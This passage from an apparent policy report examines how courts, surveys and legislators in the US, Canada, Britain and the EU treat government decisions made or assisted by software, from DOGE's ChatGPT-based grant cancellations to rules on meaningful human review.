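Fox combined the answers with ratings by the endowment's own staff. Michael McDonald, the acting chairman, held the legal authority over grants but did not know that anyone had used ChatGPT. He asked DOGE to spare projects whose listed rationale showed no link to DEI, but Fox and his colleague refused. DOGE staff then typed McDonald's signature on the termination letters and sent them.

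On 7 May 2026, Judge Colleen McMahon ruled that the government had punished grantees for their viewpoints and discriminated unconstitutionally, and that DOGE had no legal power to choose which grants to end. She permanently barred the government from enforcing the terminations, and the endowment has begun restoring grants, according to Middle Tennessee State University. The law firm Feldesman, in *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants*, reads the decision as a warning that an agency cannot use AI-assisted review to justify unlawful conduct. McMahon did not hold that using ChatGPT was unlawful in itself. The government would presumably also have lost if a team with as little authority had sorted the grants by hand using the same criteria.

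She suspected that ChatGPT had inferred what Fox wanted and supplied it, but nobody tested this. The answers also may not have mattered much. DOGE listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation and spared only about 40 from the Biden years, and McDonald testified that the aim was a "clean slate". If DOGE would have cancelled nearly everything anyway, ChatGPT mainly supplied reasons for a decision officials had already made.

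Generative AI therefore weakens a protection that courts have long relied on. Lund could receive a fluent letter discussing her doctor's evidence even if no official had read that evidence and software had written the letter after the refusal. The Supreme Court held in a 2019 case about the US census that an agency must give its genuine reasons, and McMahon cited that ruling in explaining why the government had to produce more records. But a court can tell whether a reason is genuine only if it can see when and how the agency produced it.

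The government had first handed over 27 documents, none of which mentioned ChatGPT, and described them as the complete record. In December 2025 McMahon ordered the government to add everything that the decision-makers had considered, directly or indirectly, and it produced about 3,700 more documents, including material on the use of ChatGPT. Agencies should therefore expect prompts and answers to count as part of the record when staff rely on them. A fuller record will not help someone who has no reason to suspect that software was involved, unless the agency has to disclose its use.

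Few other courts seem to have ruled on generative AI in agency decisions. In November 2025 a federal judge in Chicago, Sara Ellis, noted that an immigration agent had asked ChatGPT to write a use-of-force report from a one-sentence description and some images. She thought this further undermined the credibility of such reports. An appeal court had suspended her injunction for reasons unrelated to the software.

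### Canadian immigration software

Canadian visa officers use a program called Chinook, which displays the details of many applications together and helps officers write their notes. Applicants have argued that Chinook or other software decided their cases. Haghshenas, an Iranian man who wanted a work permit to start a lift business, made this argument and lost in the Federal Court in 2023. Justice Henry Brown found that an officer had made the decision, though software had helped to assemble the information. He said the court had to judge whether the decision was reasonable on the record, whether or not anyone had used artificial intelligence.

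Because this approach requires only reasons, a court can overturn a refusal that ignores the applicant's evidence without finding out how the software works. But if software had sorted the application into a group of likely refusals before the officer opened it, the written reasons might not mention that. The officer may not know how much the sorting influenced him, as Judge Horne may not have known how much Loomis's scores influenced him. Applicants who challenge the software generally need evidence that it affected their own case, and they can seldom get it.

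In *Barre v. Canada* (2022), the main evidence was a photo match. Two Somali women had won refugee status, and the government moved to cancel it after matching their photographs with those of Kenyan students who had entered Canada. The women suspected that the government had used facial recognition software, which has made more mistakes with dark-skinned women in several tests. The government refused to reveal how it had made the match, citing an exception in privacy law for police methods, and the refugee tribunal accepted this. The Federal Court set the decision aside because the tribunal had not properly examined whether the exception applied. The court did not order the government to release any software.

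### Determinativeness, stakes or both

These rulings allow a rough test of Coglianese's view that agencies need more justification as software does more to determine the outcome and the stakes rise. The table adds *Loomis* and *Walls*, the Kansas case about a risk score.

| Case | What was at stake | Influence of the output | What the court required |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Loomis* | Six years in prison | One factor among several | The inputs and independent reasons |
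| *Walls* | A stricter form of probation | Opened an option otherwise unavailable | Every question, answer and number assigned |
| Houston | A teacher's job | Close to settling the outcome | A way to verify the score |
| AERIUS | Farm permits and protected nature | Central to the permit | Choices, data and assumptions |
| Italian teachers | Where a teacher works | Settled it | The logic, and a person able to reject the result |
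| Dun & Bradstreet Austria | A phone contract at €10 a month | Strong | An intelligible explanation |
| BOSCO | A discount on electricity bills | Settled eligibility | The source code |
| Haghshenas | A work permit | Organised the file | Reasonable reasons |
| *Barre* | Refugee status | Main evidence | A proper examination of the claim to secrecy |

Courts required more explanation when the software's output did more to determine the decision, but higher stakes did not have the same effect. Loomis had the most to lose of the three Americans but could not learn how his score was calculated, while a woman who was refused a cheap phone contract won the right to an explanation.

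Different legal systems may account for much of this. The European rulings mostly rest on data protection, transparency or general administrative law, under which people do not have to show that the software might lead to the loss of their liberty or job. The law was more similar across the three American cases, and the courts still gave the least scrutiny to the score with the least influence. This is some evidence that determinativeness matters, but it is weak because there are only three cases and Loomis, unlike Walls, had already seen his answers.

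The stakes seem to matter mainly in determining whether legal protections apply. Houston's teachers had to show a property interest in their jobs before due process applied. Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, but a decision about a phone contract qualified. Once protections apply, higher stakes can still call for fuller reasons. The Supreme Court of Canada held in *Vavilov* (2019) that the reasons for a decision must reflect how severely it affects the person.

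Neither the software's role nor the stakes explain the order to release BOSCO's code. Spain's transparency law does not require people to give a reason when they request public information, and Civio was not claiming a subsidy for itself. The limits on access depended on the harm that disclosure might do.

SyRI does not fit the pattern either, since the Hague court objected to the state's secrecy even though officials made the final decisions. An agency that treats its software as low-risk because officials make the final decision may still have to explain it, especially if it runs the software on a whole population.

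## What experiments and surveys show about public acceptance

Coglianese expected both public resistance and the risk of lawsuits to grow as software takes over more of a decision. Researchers test predictions about public resistance mainly with vignette experiments. They write a short account of a government decision, randomly assign readers to versions that differ in a detail, such as whether an official or a computer decides, and ask how fair the procedure is. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference between the versions' average ratings probably comes from that detail. The ratings are evidence only of perceived legitimacy.

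Many of these researchers start from procedural justice theory, which John Thibaut and Laurens Walker set out in the 1970s and Tom Tyler later applied to the police and courts. It holds that people care how an authority reaches a decision as well as what it decides. They want a decision-maker who is neutral, tries to get the facts right, lets them speak and shows them respect, which they take as a sign of their standing in the community. Tyler argued that people who consider a procedure fair are more willing to obey the law and cooperate with the authorities. The theory leaves open how people will react to software, which may seem more neutral than an official but may also be more impersonal.

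### An official, software, or both

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, recruited 1,598 Americans through MTurk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person read about sending police to high-crime areas, admitting pupils to a school and settling refugees, and rated the fairness of each procedure from 1 to 7. Nobody learned how any case ended. The researchers randomly assigned each reader to one of four arrangements, and the same arrangement applied to all three decisions. These were the average ratings:

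| | Official alone | Official analyses every case and also uses software | Official usually just follows the software | Software alone, no override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policing | 4.51 | 5.02 | 4.74 | 4.50 |
| School admissions | 5.15 | 5.29 | 4.86 | 4.70 |
| Settling refugees | 5.00 | 5.29 | 4.94 | 4.71 |
| **All three** | **4.89** | **5.20** | **4.84** | **4.64** |

Readers most preferred officials who used decision support and also did their own analysis, so they did not simply dislike software. They rated officials who usually followed the software, which is close to a default output, about the same as officials working alone, except in school admissions, where they preferred the human board. Software that decided alone came last overall. Overall ratings fell below those for an official alone only when nobody could override the software, whereas Coglianese's grid suggests that opposition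 rises steadily from decision support to final automated decisions.

The differences are small. Replacing the official with software lowered the average rating by a quarter of a point. If the ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.55, the figure the researchers used in their checks, about 28 per cent of readers would rate an official alone below the middle of the scale, and about 34 per cent would rate software alone below it. Ratings also fell by 0.27 points between the first scenario a person read and the third, so the order of the scenarios mattered about as much as whether an official or software decided.

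Other experiments mostly found similar results. In a large vignette experiment on automated decisions, people thought a human who made the final decision after an automated recommendation was as fair as a human who dominated the process, and fairer than an algorithm alone. Demir, Rose and colleagues (*AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, 2026) found the same among 264 people who rated court decisions. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach report that Simmons (2018) asked 600 people about bail, and they considered a judge who used a computer program as fair as one who did not. Most people would therefore probably not object to the arrangement in *Loomis*, at least as the court described it.

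In an online experiment, Naomi Aoki tested whether people trust AI in public services more if they are told that humans are still involved, according to the University of Tokyo (2020). In her paper's title, she called this assurance important for public trust.

Researchers disagree about why people rate software that decides alone as less fair than an official. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants expected the two to be about equally accurate, and adjusting for expected accuracy hardly changed the gap in fairness ratings. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reports two US experiments on robot judges, in which beliefs about the judge's accuracy and thoroughness explained more of the gap than doubts about whether the judge listened or understood. Both results could be right if thoroughness matters most, because Hermstrüwer and Langenbach did not ask about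 it. In that case, an agency might reassure people more by showing that its program considers every document in the file than by publishing its error rate.

### Stakes, difficulty and purpose

In *Governing algorithmic decisions* (Martin and Waldman, 2022), participants judged public policy decisions that varied in importance, data, safeguards and errors. They saw the software's decisions as more legitimate when humans supervised it, even when significant errors were likely. Supervision made the most difference for important decisions, such as those about parole, policing and healthcare.

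In a survey experiment with 958 Dutch adults, Araujo and colleagues (2020) found that participants rated algorithms and human experts about equally overall. But when the consequences were severe, as when a prosecutor decides whether to bring charges, participants considered the algorithm fairer.

Difficulty may explain part of this disagreement. Nagtegaal (2021) found that public employees preferred a human for complex tasks that are hard to quantify and an algorithm for simple ones. Many vignettes cannot separate difficulty from stakes because they compare cases like parole, which is both serious and hard to judge, with cases like a parking fine, which is neither. To separate the two, researchers would need cases such as a large but simple tax bill, or a £200 grant for the best community play. The lack of dispute over automated tax assessment in Germany suggests that difficulty matters more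 than the sum at stake, but one country's tax system is weak evidence.

Raviv (2025), in *When do Citizens Resist Using AI Algorithms in Public Policy*, ran experiments within a national US survey and found that people accepted software more readily in decisions meant to assist someone. A disability claim would count as assistance, but a fraud check on the same benefit probably would not. Public support for an agency's claims software is therefore little evidence that people would accept its fraud scores.

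### Reasons, hearings and access to the algorithm

A good letter may matter more than an official's signature. In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024), 4,250 people in Germany, matched to the population by age, gender and education, each read three letters from public authorities. The letters were about a refugee who wanted to move nearer his sister, a mother who wanted a daycare place, and a student applying for a master's course. Some readers saw letters signed by an official, and others saw unsigned letters stating that the decision was fully automated.

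The researchers also varied the reasons given in the letters. The mother's letter, for example, could give no reason, say only that the authority had followed the applicable regulations, or list the general criteria for allocating places. It could also add that the centres she had chosen were full, or that she could have been offered a place if she had considered centres further away. The table compares each letter's fairness rating, in points on a seven-point scale, with that of a signed letter without reasons. It combines the researchers' estimates, which allow for age, gender, education and parenthood.

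| Reasons in the letter | Signed by an official | Fully automated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −0.58 |
| "Applicable regulations" | +0.40 | −0.28 |
| General criteria | +0.34 | −0.10 |
| Criteria, and what would have changed the result | +0.74 | +0.53 |
| Criteria, and the cause in this case | +0.82 | +0.64 |

Individual reasons cut the penalty for automation from 0.58 points to about 0.2. An automated letter with individual reasons also scored more than half a point higher than a signed letter with none. This suggests that an explanation can do more for perceived fairness than human involvement, although the only human involvement here was a signature. A caseworker who telephoned the mother might have raised the ratings further.

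Overall, it made no difference whether the letter named the cause or described what would have changed the result. This is encouraging for the kind of explanation the EU's Court of Justice suggested in the Dun & Bradstreet case. However, readers of the daycare letter preferred to be told that the centres were full, perhaps because the alternative seemed to blame the mother for her choices.

A sentence that told the mother only that the authority had followed the regulations still raised the ratings, by 0.40 points in signed letters and 0.30 in automated ones. Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, found that any form of explanation also increased trust when software made recommendations to people using police services online, including in a second study with 1,005 people. They suggested that people may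 respond to the government's visible effort to explain, whatever the explanation contains. If so, an agency could win trust with fluent letters that leave out the real reason for a refusal.

Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, compared explaining a decision with giving outsiders access to the algorithm. He used scenarios involving a visa refusal, where officials had little discretion, and a suspicion of welfare fraud, where they had more. Explanation affected trust more than access did. According to a database of replications kept by FORRT, a network that promotes open research, Fang and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 and confirmed the benefit of explaining, but found that access mattered too. Even if access did nothing for trust, it could still be worth giving for the reasons that applied to the BOSCO code.

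People also value a chance to speak. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia varied whether a human or an AI judge handled a consumer dispute, bail decision or sentencing, whether there was a hearing, and whether people could understand the decision. A hearing raised fairness ratings for both kinds of judge. An AI judge that held a hearing or gave an understandable decision could seem as fair as a human judge who did not.

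That comparison favours the AI judge, since the human judge would also have gained from a hearing. It still matters for benefits agencies, where many claimants now get no hearing. Lund might welcome a program that asked her to describe her bad days. But that shouldn't reassure her if the program then ignored her answer, as Australia's aged care algorithm ignores assessors' notes.

### Whether people notice a nominal human role

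Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants distinguished substantial from slight human involvement, rating officials who analysed every case 0.36 points higher than officials who usually followed the software. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, found no such sensitivity among 7,651 participants in two experiments on sentencing, bail and arbitration. Having a judge review an algorithm's recommendation and make the final decision closed the gap in perceived fairness between the algorithm and a judge working alone, even when the review was minimal. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which token oversight makes a flawed system look legitimate.

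The difference may come from how the experiments described the human's work. The judge briefly reviewed every case, whereas Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's officials did their own analysis only sometimes. People might accept a brief review but object when there is none. In both experiments, though, the researchers told readers how much work the human had done. Lund would not know this, because her letter would show only a caseworker's name.

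An agency that wanted only public approval would therefore have little reason to pay for careful review. A signature costs less, and Henning and Langenbach found that it raised ratings by more than half a point when the letter gave no reasons. This supports Green's concern, from the studies of officials, that a promise of human oversight can make a poor tool acceptable. Surveys that find support for "human involvement" do not show how much involvement an agency needs.

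Human oversight does not always make decisions seem fairer. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) cites an experiment in which the right to contest a decision made it seem fairer but human oversight had no detectable effect. Claimants can also check a right to contest more easily than human oversight, because they can see whether there is an address for objections and whether anyone answers.

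### Results, errors and bias

A favourable result can outweigh a bad procedure in people's judgements of fairness. In one online experiment, people rated an algorithm as fairer when it predicted in their favour, and this effect was larger than the drop in ratings when the algorithm was described as very biased against particular groups. A system that approves nearly everyone could therefore score well in a survey while treating a minority unfairly.

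Procedure may matter most to people who get bad outcomes. *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate* (Martin and Waldman, 2022), a study of decisions by companies, also found that good outcomes seemed more legitimate than bad ones. Notices and impact statements generally did not help. An appeal process did make bad outcomes seem more legitimate, but neither an appeal nor a good outcome could make up for using arbitrary or morally dubious factors, such as the day of the week or race. These findings probably apply to agencies too, although people can switch companies more easily than benefits offices.

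Studies differ on whether people judge mistakes by software more harshly than mistakes by humans. In their study of public policy, Martin and Waldman found that an error reduced the perceived legitimacy of a human decision-maker more than that of an algorithm. Safeguards for personal data made no difference, which suggests that people see these decisions more as a matter of justice than of privacy. But in another experiment, people judged an algorithm more harshly than a human analyst who made identical predictions, and biased mistakes tended to widen the gap. People may forgive software more readily for ordinary mistakes than for discrimination. If so, the Dutch tax administration's use of nationality in its childcare model would have damaged trust more than miscalculating a few payments.

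Trust in the software also differs from trust in the agency that uses it. Collins and Jones (2023), in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Social Trust in American Institutions*, asked a nationally representative sample about government, companies, police and hospitals, some of which they described as using AI. People generally trusted institutions less when told they used AI, but they trusted government agencies slightly more, which the researchers found puzzling. The result doesn't show how people respond to software that refuses someone a benefit.

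### When people distrust the official

A human reviewer reassures people only if they trust the human. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach report that Miller and Keiser (2021) asked Americans about enforcing traffic laws with police officers or with automatic red-light cameras. Black participants preferred the cameras when they saw a picture suggesting that black citizens were under-represented in the local police department. In Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's own study, participants rated police officers who decided alone almost the same as software (4.51 against 4.50), but they preferred a human in the other two scenarios.

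Similarly, in the 2026 courtroom experiments, a human reviewer closed the fairness gap completely among white and conservative participants, but only partly among black liberals. In an earlier version of the study, which Pascal Langenbach presented in 2025, black participants also rated robot courts below human ones, but by a smaller margin than white participants did (Tinbergen Institute's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* (2025)). The researchers did not establish why, but one plausible reason is that people who expect a human judge to be biased are less reassured by having one.

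Students surveyed by Marcinkowski and colleagues (2020) considered an algorithm fairer and less biased than a university admissions committee. This view is a reasonable response to real doubts about officials, but it is weak evidence that the software is fairer. People who prefer a score to a biased judge may not know that a score's errors can also fall unequally on different groups, as those of the COMPAS risk assessment tool did. An agency would learn more by asking such people what they object to in the present system.

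### From a questionnaire to a lawsuit

Online samples differ from the people agencies deal with. In Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's experiment, 63 per cent of participants were men, nearly half were aged 25 to 34, and more than three quarters had a degree. Ratings fell with age and rose with education, so disability claimants might well rate all four arrangements lower, though that by itself would not change the gaps between the arrangements. Henning and Langenbach avoided some of this problem by using quotas for their German sample, but the quotas stopped at age 69 and would have missed most people who need aged care.

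Participants also judge invented decisions about other people. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach asked participants whether they would want the procedure if it affected them personally, and the answers did not differ from those about its use for the public. They add that vignettes have predicted real behaviour well in some earlier tests. Even so, participants only imagine losing an income, and they spend a minute rating a decision that may affect a claimant for months.

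People's behavior may also differ from what they say. *Trust in Public Policy Algorithms* (Kennedy, Waggoner and Ward, 2019) reports experiments on tasks such as forecasting, in which people gave an algorithm's advice at least as much weight as advice from other sources. Someone may use a program to improve their own forecast and still object when an agency uses one to decide their claim, because they can ignore the advice but not the decision.

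Attitudes may change as people get used to automation, but one experiment suggests that brief contact is not enough. Researchers hired over 1,500 Americans for paid online tasks and surveyed them three times. Either an algorithm or a human employer chose and assigned the tasks. Working for an algorithmic boss had no detectable effect on support for AI in public policy. Longer or harsher contact, such as years of automatic tax bills or a false accusation of fraud, might still change minds.

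None of these experiments measured whether people complained, appealed or sued. Participants most liked having an official who uses software and also analyses the case. The Dutch state claimed a similar arrangement for SyRI, which was still challenged in court over matters that these vignettes leave out, such as secrecy. The results might have been a better guide to the Australian aged care dispute, since participants gave the lowest ratings to software that nobody could overrule.

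Average ratings are also a poor guide to lawsuits because a lawsuit needs so few people. If the bell-curve estimate above held for 10,000 claimants, about 2,800 would consider a decision unfair if an official made it, and 3,400 if software did. Both figures far exceed the seven people needed for an Australian class action, so a lawsuit is more likely to depend on whether these people have a legal ground, a lawyer, and enough information to know that others received the same wrong result. To test whether ratings predict appeals, researchers could ask an agency's real claimants to rate the procedure and then, with their consent, check which of them appealed.

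## What legislators and governments require at each degree of automation

In the sentencing and bail experiments, people found a judge's brief review of an algorithm's recommendation about as fair as a careful one, so a government that wants careful reviews has to require them. Several governments have written rules on how much software may decide and what an agency owes people in return. These rules differ most in what triggers them. Canada's apply when software helps an official decide, the US budget office's when the software's output is a main basis for the decision, and Britain's when no person was meaningfully involved.

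### Canada's rules for software that only assists

Canadian federal departments must follow the Treasury Board of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The board, a cabinet committee that oversees the public service, launched the directive in 2019. It applies to any technology that "either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers" in decisions that affect a person's rights, privileges or interests.

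The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* gives examples of systems the Directive covers, such as software that recommends denying a benefit, estimates the probability of fraud, or summarises a client's information for an officer. Launching an investigation into someone's conduct also counts as an administrative decision. A Canadian department with a fraud score like those in France and the Netherlands would therefore have to comply, even if an official made every benefit decision afterwards. The main gaps are older systems not significantly modified since April 2020 and bodies exempt under their own statutes, including the tax agency.

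Before launching a system, a department completes a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and publishes the result. The score puts the system at one of four levels:

| Level | Share of maximum score | Likely effects of the decision | Who may make the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Brief and reversible | Software |
| II | 26–50% | Short-term and probably reversible | Software |
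| III | 51–75% | Ongoing and hard to reverse | A human |
| IV | 76–100% | Irreversible and perpetual | A human |

Higher levels also require more outside expert review and training. The department's most senior official must approve a level III system, and the Treasury Board must approve a level IV system.

The levels resemble Coglianese's stakes, but the score also measures much besides stakes. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* assigns up to 169 points across 65 risk questions. Questions about the decision's impact are worth at most 52 points, those about the data the system uses 55, and those about the type of decision 8. A system that scored the maximum for impact and type of decision and nothing elsewhere would have 60 points, or 36 per cent, which would put it at level II, where software may decide alone. Such a system is unlikely, because one that could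 do that much harm would normally score on other questions too, but a department could still face lighter duties than the consequences deserve.

A department can also take 15 per cent off its risk score by earning at least 80 per cent of the points for precautions, such as audit trails and consultation. For example, a system with 95 risk points (56 per cent, level III) and 62 of the 77 points for precautions would drop to 80.75 risk points (48 per cent, level II). Good precautions do reduce risk, but here they would also remove the requirement for a human to make the final decision. The instructions also tell departments to pick the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. On risk questions, this makes a system look safer when the department knows less about it, and Mulligan and Bamberger found that agencies in the United States often know little about software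 they have bought.

The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025 to strengthen senior officials' accountability and the monitoring of systems, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The government's 2024 draft of the changes, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, would have made departments record each time a person overrode the software and use those records to correct faults. It would also have required that reviewers at levels III and IV check each output for accuracy and be able to override it. Departments had until 24 June 2026 to make older systems comply, according to *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector* in The Button Newsletter, which a digital consultancy publishes.

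The directive is an internal instruction. A department that ignores it faces consequences from the Treasury Board, but a claimant would probably have to rely on ordinary judicial review.

### The US budget office's "principal basis"

In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that prepares the federal budget and directs how agencies operate, sent agencies memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. It replaced a Biden administration memorandum but kept much of the earlier one's structure, including a chief AI officer in each agency, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*. In *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, Friedler (2025) calls such documents "intermediate instruments", which turn broad principles into working procedures.

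Most of the duties apply only to "high-impact" AI. Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order* quotes the definition, which requires the AI's output to be "a principal basis" for a decision or action that has legal force or other significant consequences in areas such as health and safety. The word "a" allows for more than one principal basis, so a model could qualify even if an official relied equally on its prediction and a doctor's letter.

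An agency that uses high-impact AI must test it before deployment, monitor it afterwards, train staff, ensure that a person can intervene, and offer affected people a remedy or appeal. If the system does not meet these requirements, the agency must pause or stop using it, unless the agency grants itself a waiver. Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* reports that agencies must publish their waivers and the reasons for them.

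Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they complied, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. They also publish annual inventories of their AI, and OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires them to report every high-impact use individually. Outsiders will still find it hard to judge how well agencies complied, because each agency classifies its own systems and the inventories don't show whether it was right to leave a system out of the high-impact category.

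Classification matters a great deal under the American rules because they have only one threshold. A Canadian department that gets a system lowered from level III to level II still has duties, but an American agency that persuades itself that an output is a secondary basis for a decision avoids all the minimum practices.

### Britain's "meaningful human involvement"

Until this year, British agencies could let software alone make an important decision about someone only under a few exceptions. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026, replaced the UK version of Article 22 of the GDPR. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes this as a change from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The new provisions do not apply to earlier decisions.

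A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling. If a solely automated decision has a legal or similarly significant effect, the organisation must tell the person about it, let them respond and contest it, and have a human look at it on request.

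Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. Software alone may make a significant decision from such data only if the person has explicitly consented, or if a law or a contract with the person provides for the decision and there is also a substantial public interest in using the data.

Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, is writing guidance and opened a consultation on 31 March 2026. Its *Meaningful human involvement* gives the example of a recruiter who reads candidates' scores, answers and CVs before deciding. This takes her decisions outside the rules on automated decisions, but only if she does it for every candidate, not just those who score well. On this view, a benefits agency that sent officials only the refusals near the threshold would be making automated decisions in all other cases.

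The regulator also distinguishes involvement before a decision from intervention after it. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* describes intervention as a real review that could change the result. An agency therefore cannot argue that the option to request a later review means its decisions were never automated.

The Act has a weaker test for the intelligence services, whose decisions count as automated only if the process gives no "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". Under this test, Maria Lund's first refusal would not have counted as automated, because her caseworker had five days to step in, even if he never opened the file. The police and other law enforcement bodies are subject to the ordinary test, but they may omit the safeguards for reasons such as national security if someone soon reconsiders the decision with meaningful human involvement.

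### The EU's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, lists uses of AI that it classes as high-risk. These include public authorities' use of AI to judge whether people qualify for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. A listed system is not classed as high-risk if it does not materially influence decisions, for instance because it only does a narrow procedural or preparatory task. This exception never applies to systems that profile people, so a score that predicts which claimants no longer need help would still be high-risk however carefully officials reviewed it.

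Under the AI Act, a public body that uses a high-risk system will have to assign its oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. It will also have to keep logs, tell people that it uses the system on them, and assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use. A person who suffers a significant adverse decision will be able to ask what part the AI played. According to *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, the GDPR already requires human participation to be substantive, and the AI Act adds fuller oversight where the risk is high.

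These duties were to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July moved the date to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reported. The 2024 text also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make existing systems comply. For now, people in the EU who want to challenge an agency's software must rely mainly on the GDPR, including the broad reading of Article 22 in *SCHUFA*, and on national law.

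### One care package under three sets of rules

Suppose Lund also receives eight hours of help at home each week. Her agency uses a machine learning model that predicts from medical and care records who could manage without help. The model recommends ending her help, and an official approves.

In Canada, the directive applies because software recommended a denial to an officer, however long the officer spent on the file. If the system is at level III, a human must make the final decision, and the agency must notify Lund that it uses the software and explain plainly why she lost the package. If the agency's precautions had brought the system down to level II, the software could have ended the package by itself.

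In the United States, the rules depend first on who runs the programme. OMB's memorandum binds federal agencies, so it would cover a federal programme for veterans but not state-run home care like Arkansas's. To avoid the memorandum's requirements for high-impact uses, a federal agency would have to argue that the recommendation was not a principal basis for the decision, which is hard if the official saw little else. Mondaq's *Watch What the Federal Government Does, Not What It Says* notes that the memorandum's examples of such uses include "allocation of care in the context of public insurance". The agency would probably have to test the model, monitor it and give Lund an appeal, but it could let the model end packages without any official involved if it met the minimum practices.

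Under British law, whether the decision is solely automated depends on what the official did. If he read her records, considered whether the model had missed anything, and could have refused its recommendation, the decision is not solely automated. If he approved the recommendation within seconds, the decision probably is solely automated, particularly as the model profiles her. In that case, because the decision uses health data, the agency would need either her explicit consent or both a law authorising the decision and a substantial public interest. Otherwise, ending the package would be unlawful.

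| | The official approves within seconds | The official examines the whole file |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Directive applies | Directive applies |
| US federal agency | Memorandum applies | Memorandum applies if the recommendation is still a principal basis |
| UK | Limits on health data and safeguards apply | Neither applies, though general data protection law does |

Lund's loss is the same in all six cells. The Canadian approach of testing the software regardless of who decides seems safer, because an official who examines her file could not catch a fault in how the model weighs accurate records. He may catch other errors, so an agency could reasonably say that she needs fewer safeguards when he has examined her file.

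### Why a nominal reviewer is tempting

If a law imposes duties only when no human takes part, an agency can avoid them by adding one. Suppose the model recommends ending 6,000 care packages a year. The agency has three options, and the middle one assumes that a fifth of people contest the decision:

| What the agency does | Staff time a year | Probable status under British law |
|---|---|---|
| An official spends one minute approving each recommendation | 100 hours | Solely automated, if anyone finds out |
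| Software decides, and officials spend 40 minutes on each contested case | 800 hours | Solely automated, with safeguards |
| An official spends 20 minutes on every recommendation | 2,000 hours | Meaningful human involvement |

The one-minute approval is the cheapest option and protects Lund least. It is unlawful if the agency then treats the decisions as human ones, but she would have trouble discovering that. The agency has to notify her only if the decision is automated, and an agency that has convinced itself that a human decided will send an ordinary letter with an official's name on it. To show that she should have received the notice, she would need to know how long the official spent on her case. In Canada she would receive the notice whether or not the decision counted as a human one.

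The word "meaningful" in the British Act serves the same purpose as the European guidelines' warning against "fabricating human involvement", which the Dutch data protection authority quotes in *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025). It means that an agency cannot lawfully use one-minute approvals to avoid the safeguards, though a regulator still has to catch agencies that do.

British ministers could make the test more precise, because the Act lets them specify by regulation when human involvement is meaningful, subject to a vote in Parliament. They could require reviewers to open the underlying records and to record a reason whether they agree or disagree. They could also use this power to declare a quick glance sufficient.

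An agency with a real human reviewer still has other obligations. *Humans in the lead* (2026), by LOTI, London's local government technology office, and the law firm Shoosmiths, notes that many decisions outside the automated-decision rules still need human review and transparency under wider data protection law or public sector rules. It says review must be "timely, meaningful, and competent". The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Checklist on human intervention of ADM* (2026) advises the EU's own institutions, which the Supervisor oversees, to document their oversight and match it to the risk, with more formal and robust checks for higher-risk processing. Such advice mainly helps agencies that are already willing to follow it.

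New York nearly adopted a firmer rule. In 2024 its legislature passed a bill that barred state agencies from using automated systems in delivering public assistance without continuing, meaningful human review, and the governor signed it that December. Amendments in early 2025 reduced it mainly to an inventory of the state's AI and disclosure of the tools agencies use in employment decisions. The original bill would have required agencies to show that their reviewers did something, rather than exempting agencies simply for having reviewers. But without a test of what reviewers achieve, it could still have created the false reassurance that Green warned of.

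The Administrative Conference of the United States, which commissioned Coglianese's report, addressed the same danger in its Statement 20, *Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, in December 2020, warning that staff may hand too much responsibility to software and miss its errors. It considered this risk tolerable in some settings, for example if a system had recently proved much better than the alternatives, and intolerable in others. It added that officials who follow the software by reflex may in effect pass their discretion to its designer, as Bovens and Zouridis had observed in the Netherlands. The statement is only advice, and it leaves agencies to judge when the risk is tolerable. Unlike a test based on who signs, it advises them to consider how the official and the software perform together.

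### Wide definitions and harmless tools

A rule based on the influence of the output gives an agency less reason to add a nominal reviewer, but legislators still have to decide how much influence is enough. American states have tried several answers:

- Texas's 2025 law on government AI reserves its strictest standards for systems that make an important decision by themselves or are meant to be a "controlling factor" in one.
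- Colorado's 2024 AI law, aimed mainly at businesses, covered any AI output that was a "substantial factor". In the version first enacted, this meant a factor that assists in an important decision and is capable of altering its outcome. The legislature has since postponed it.
- Virginia's legislature passed a bill in 2025 that used the words "principal basis" but defined them as using an output without human review or meaningful human consideration. The governor vetoed it.

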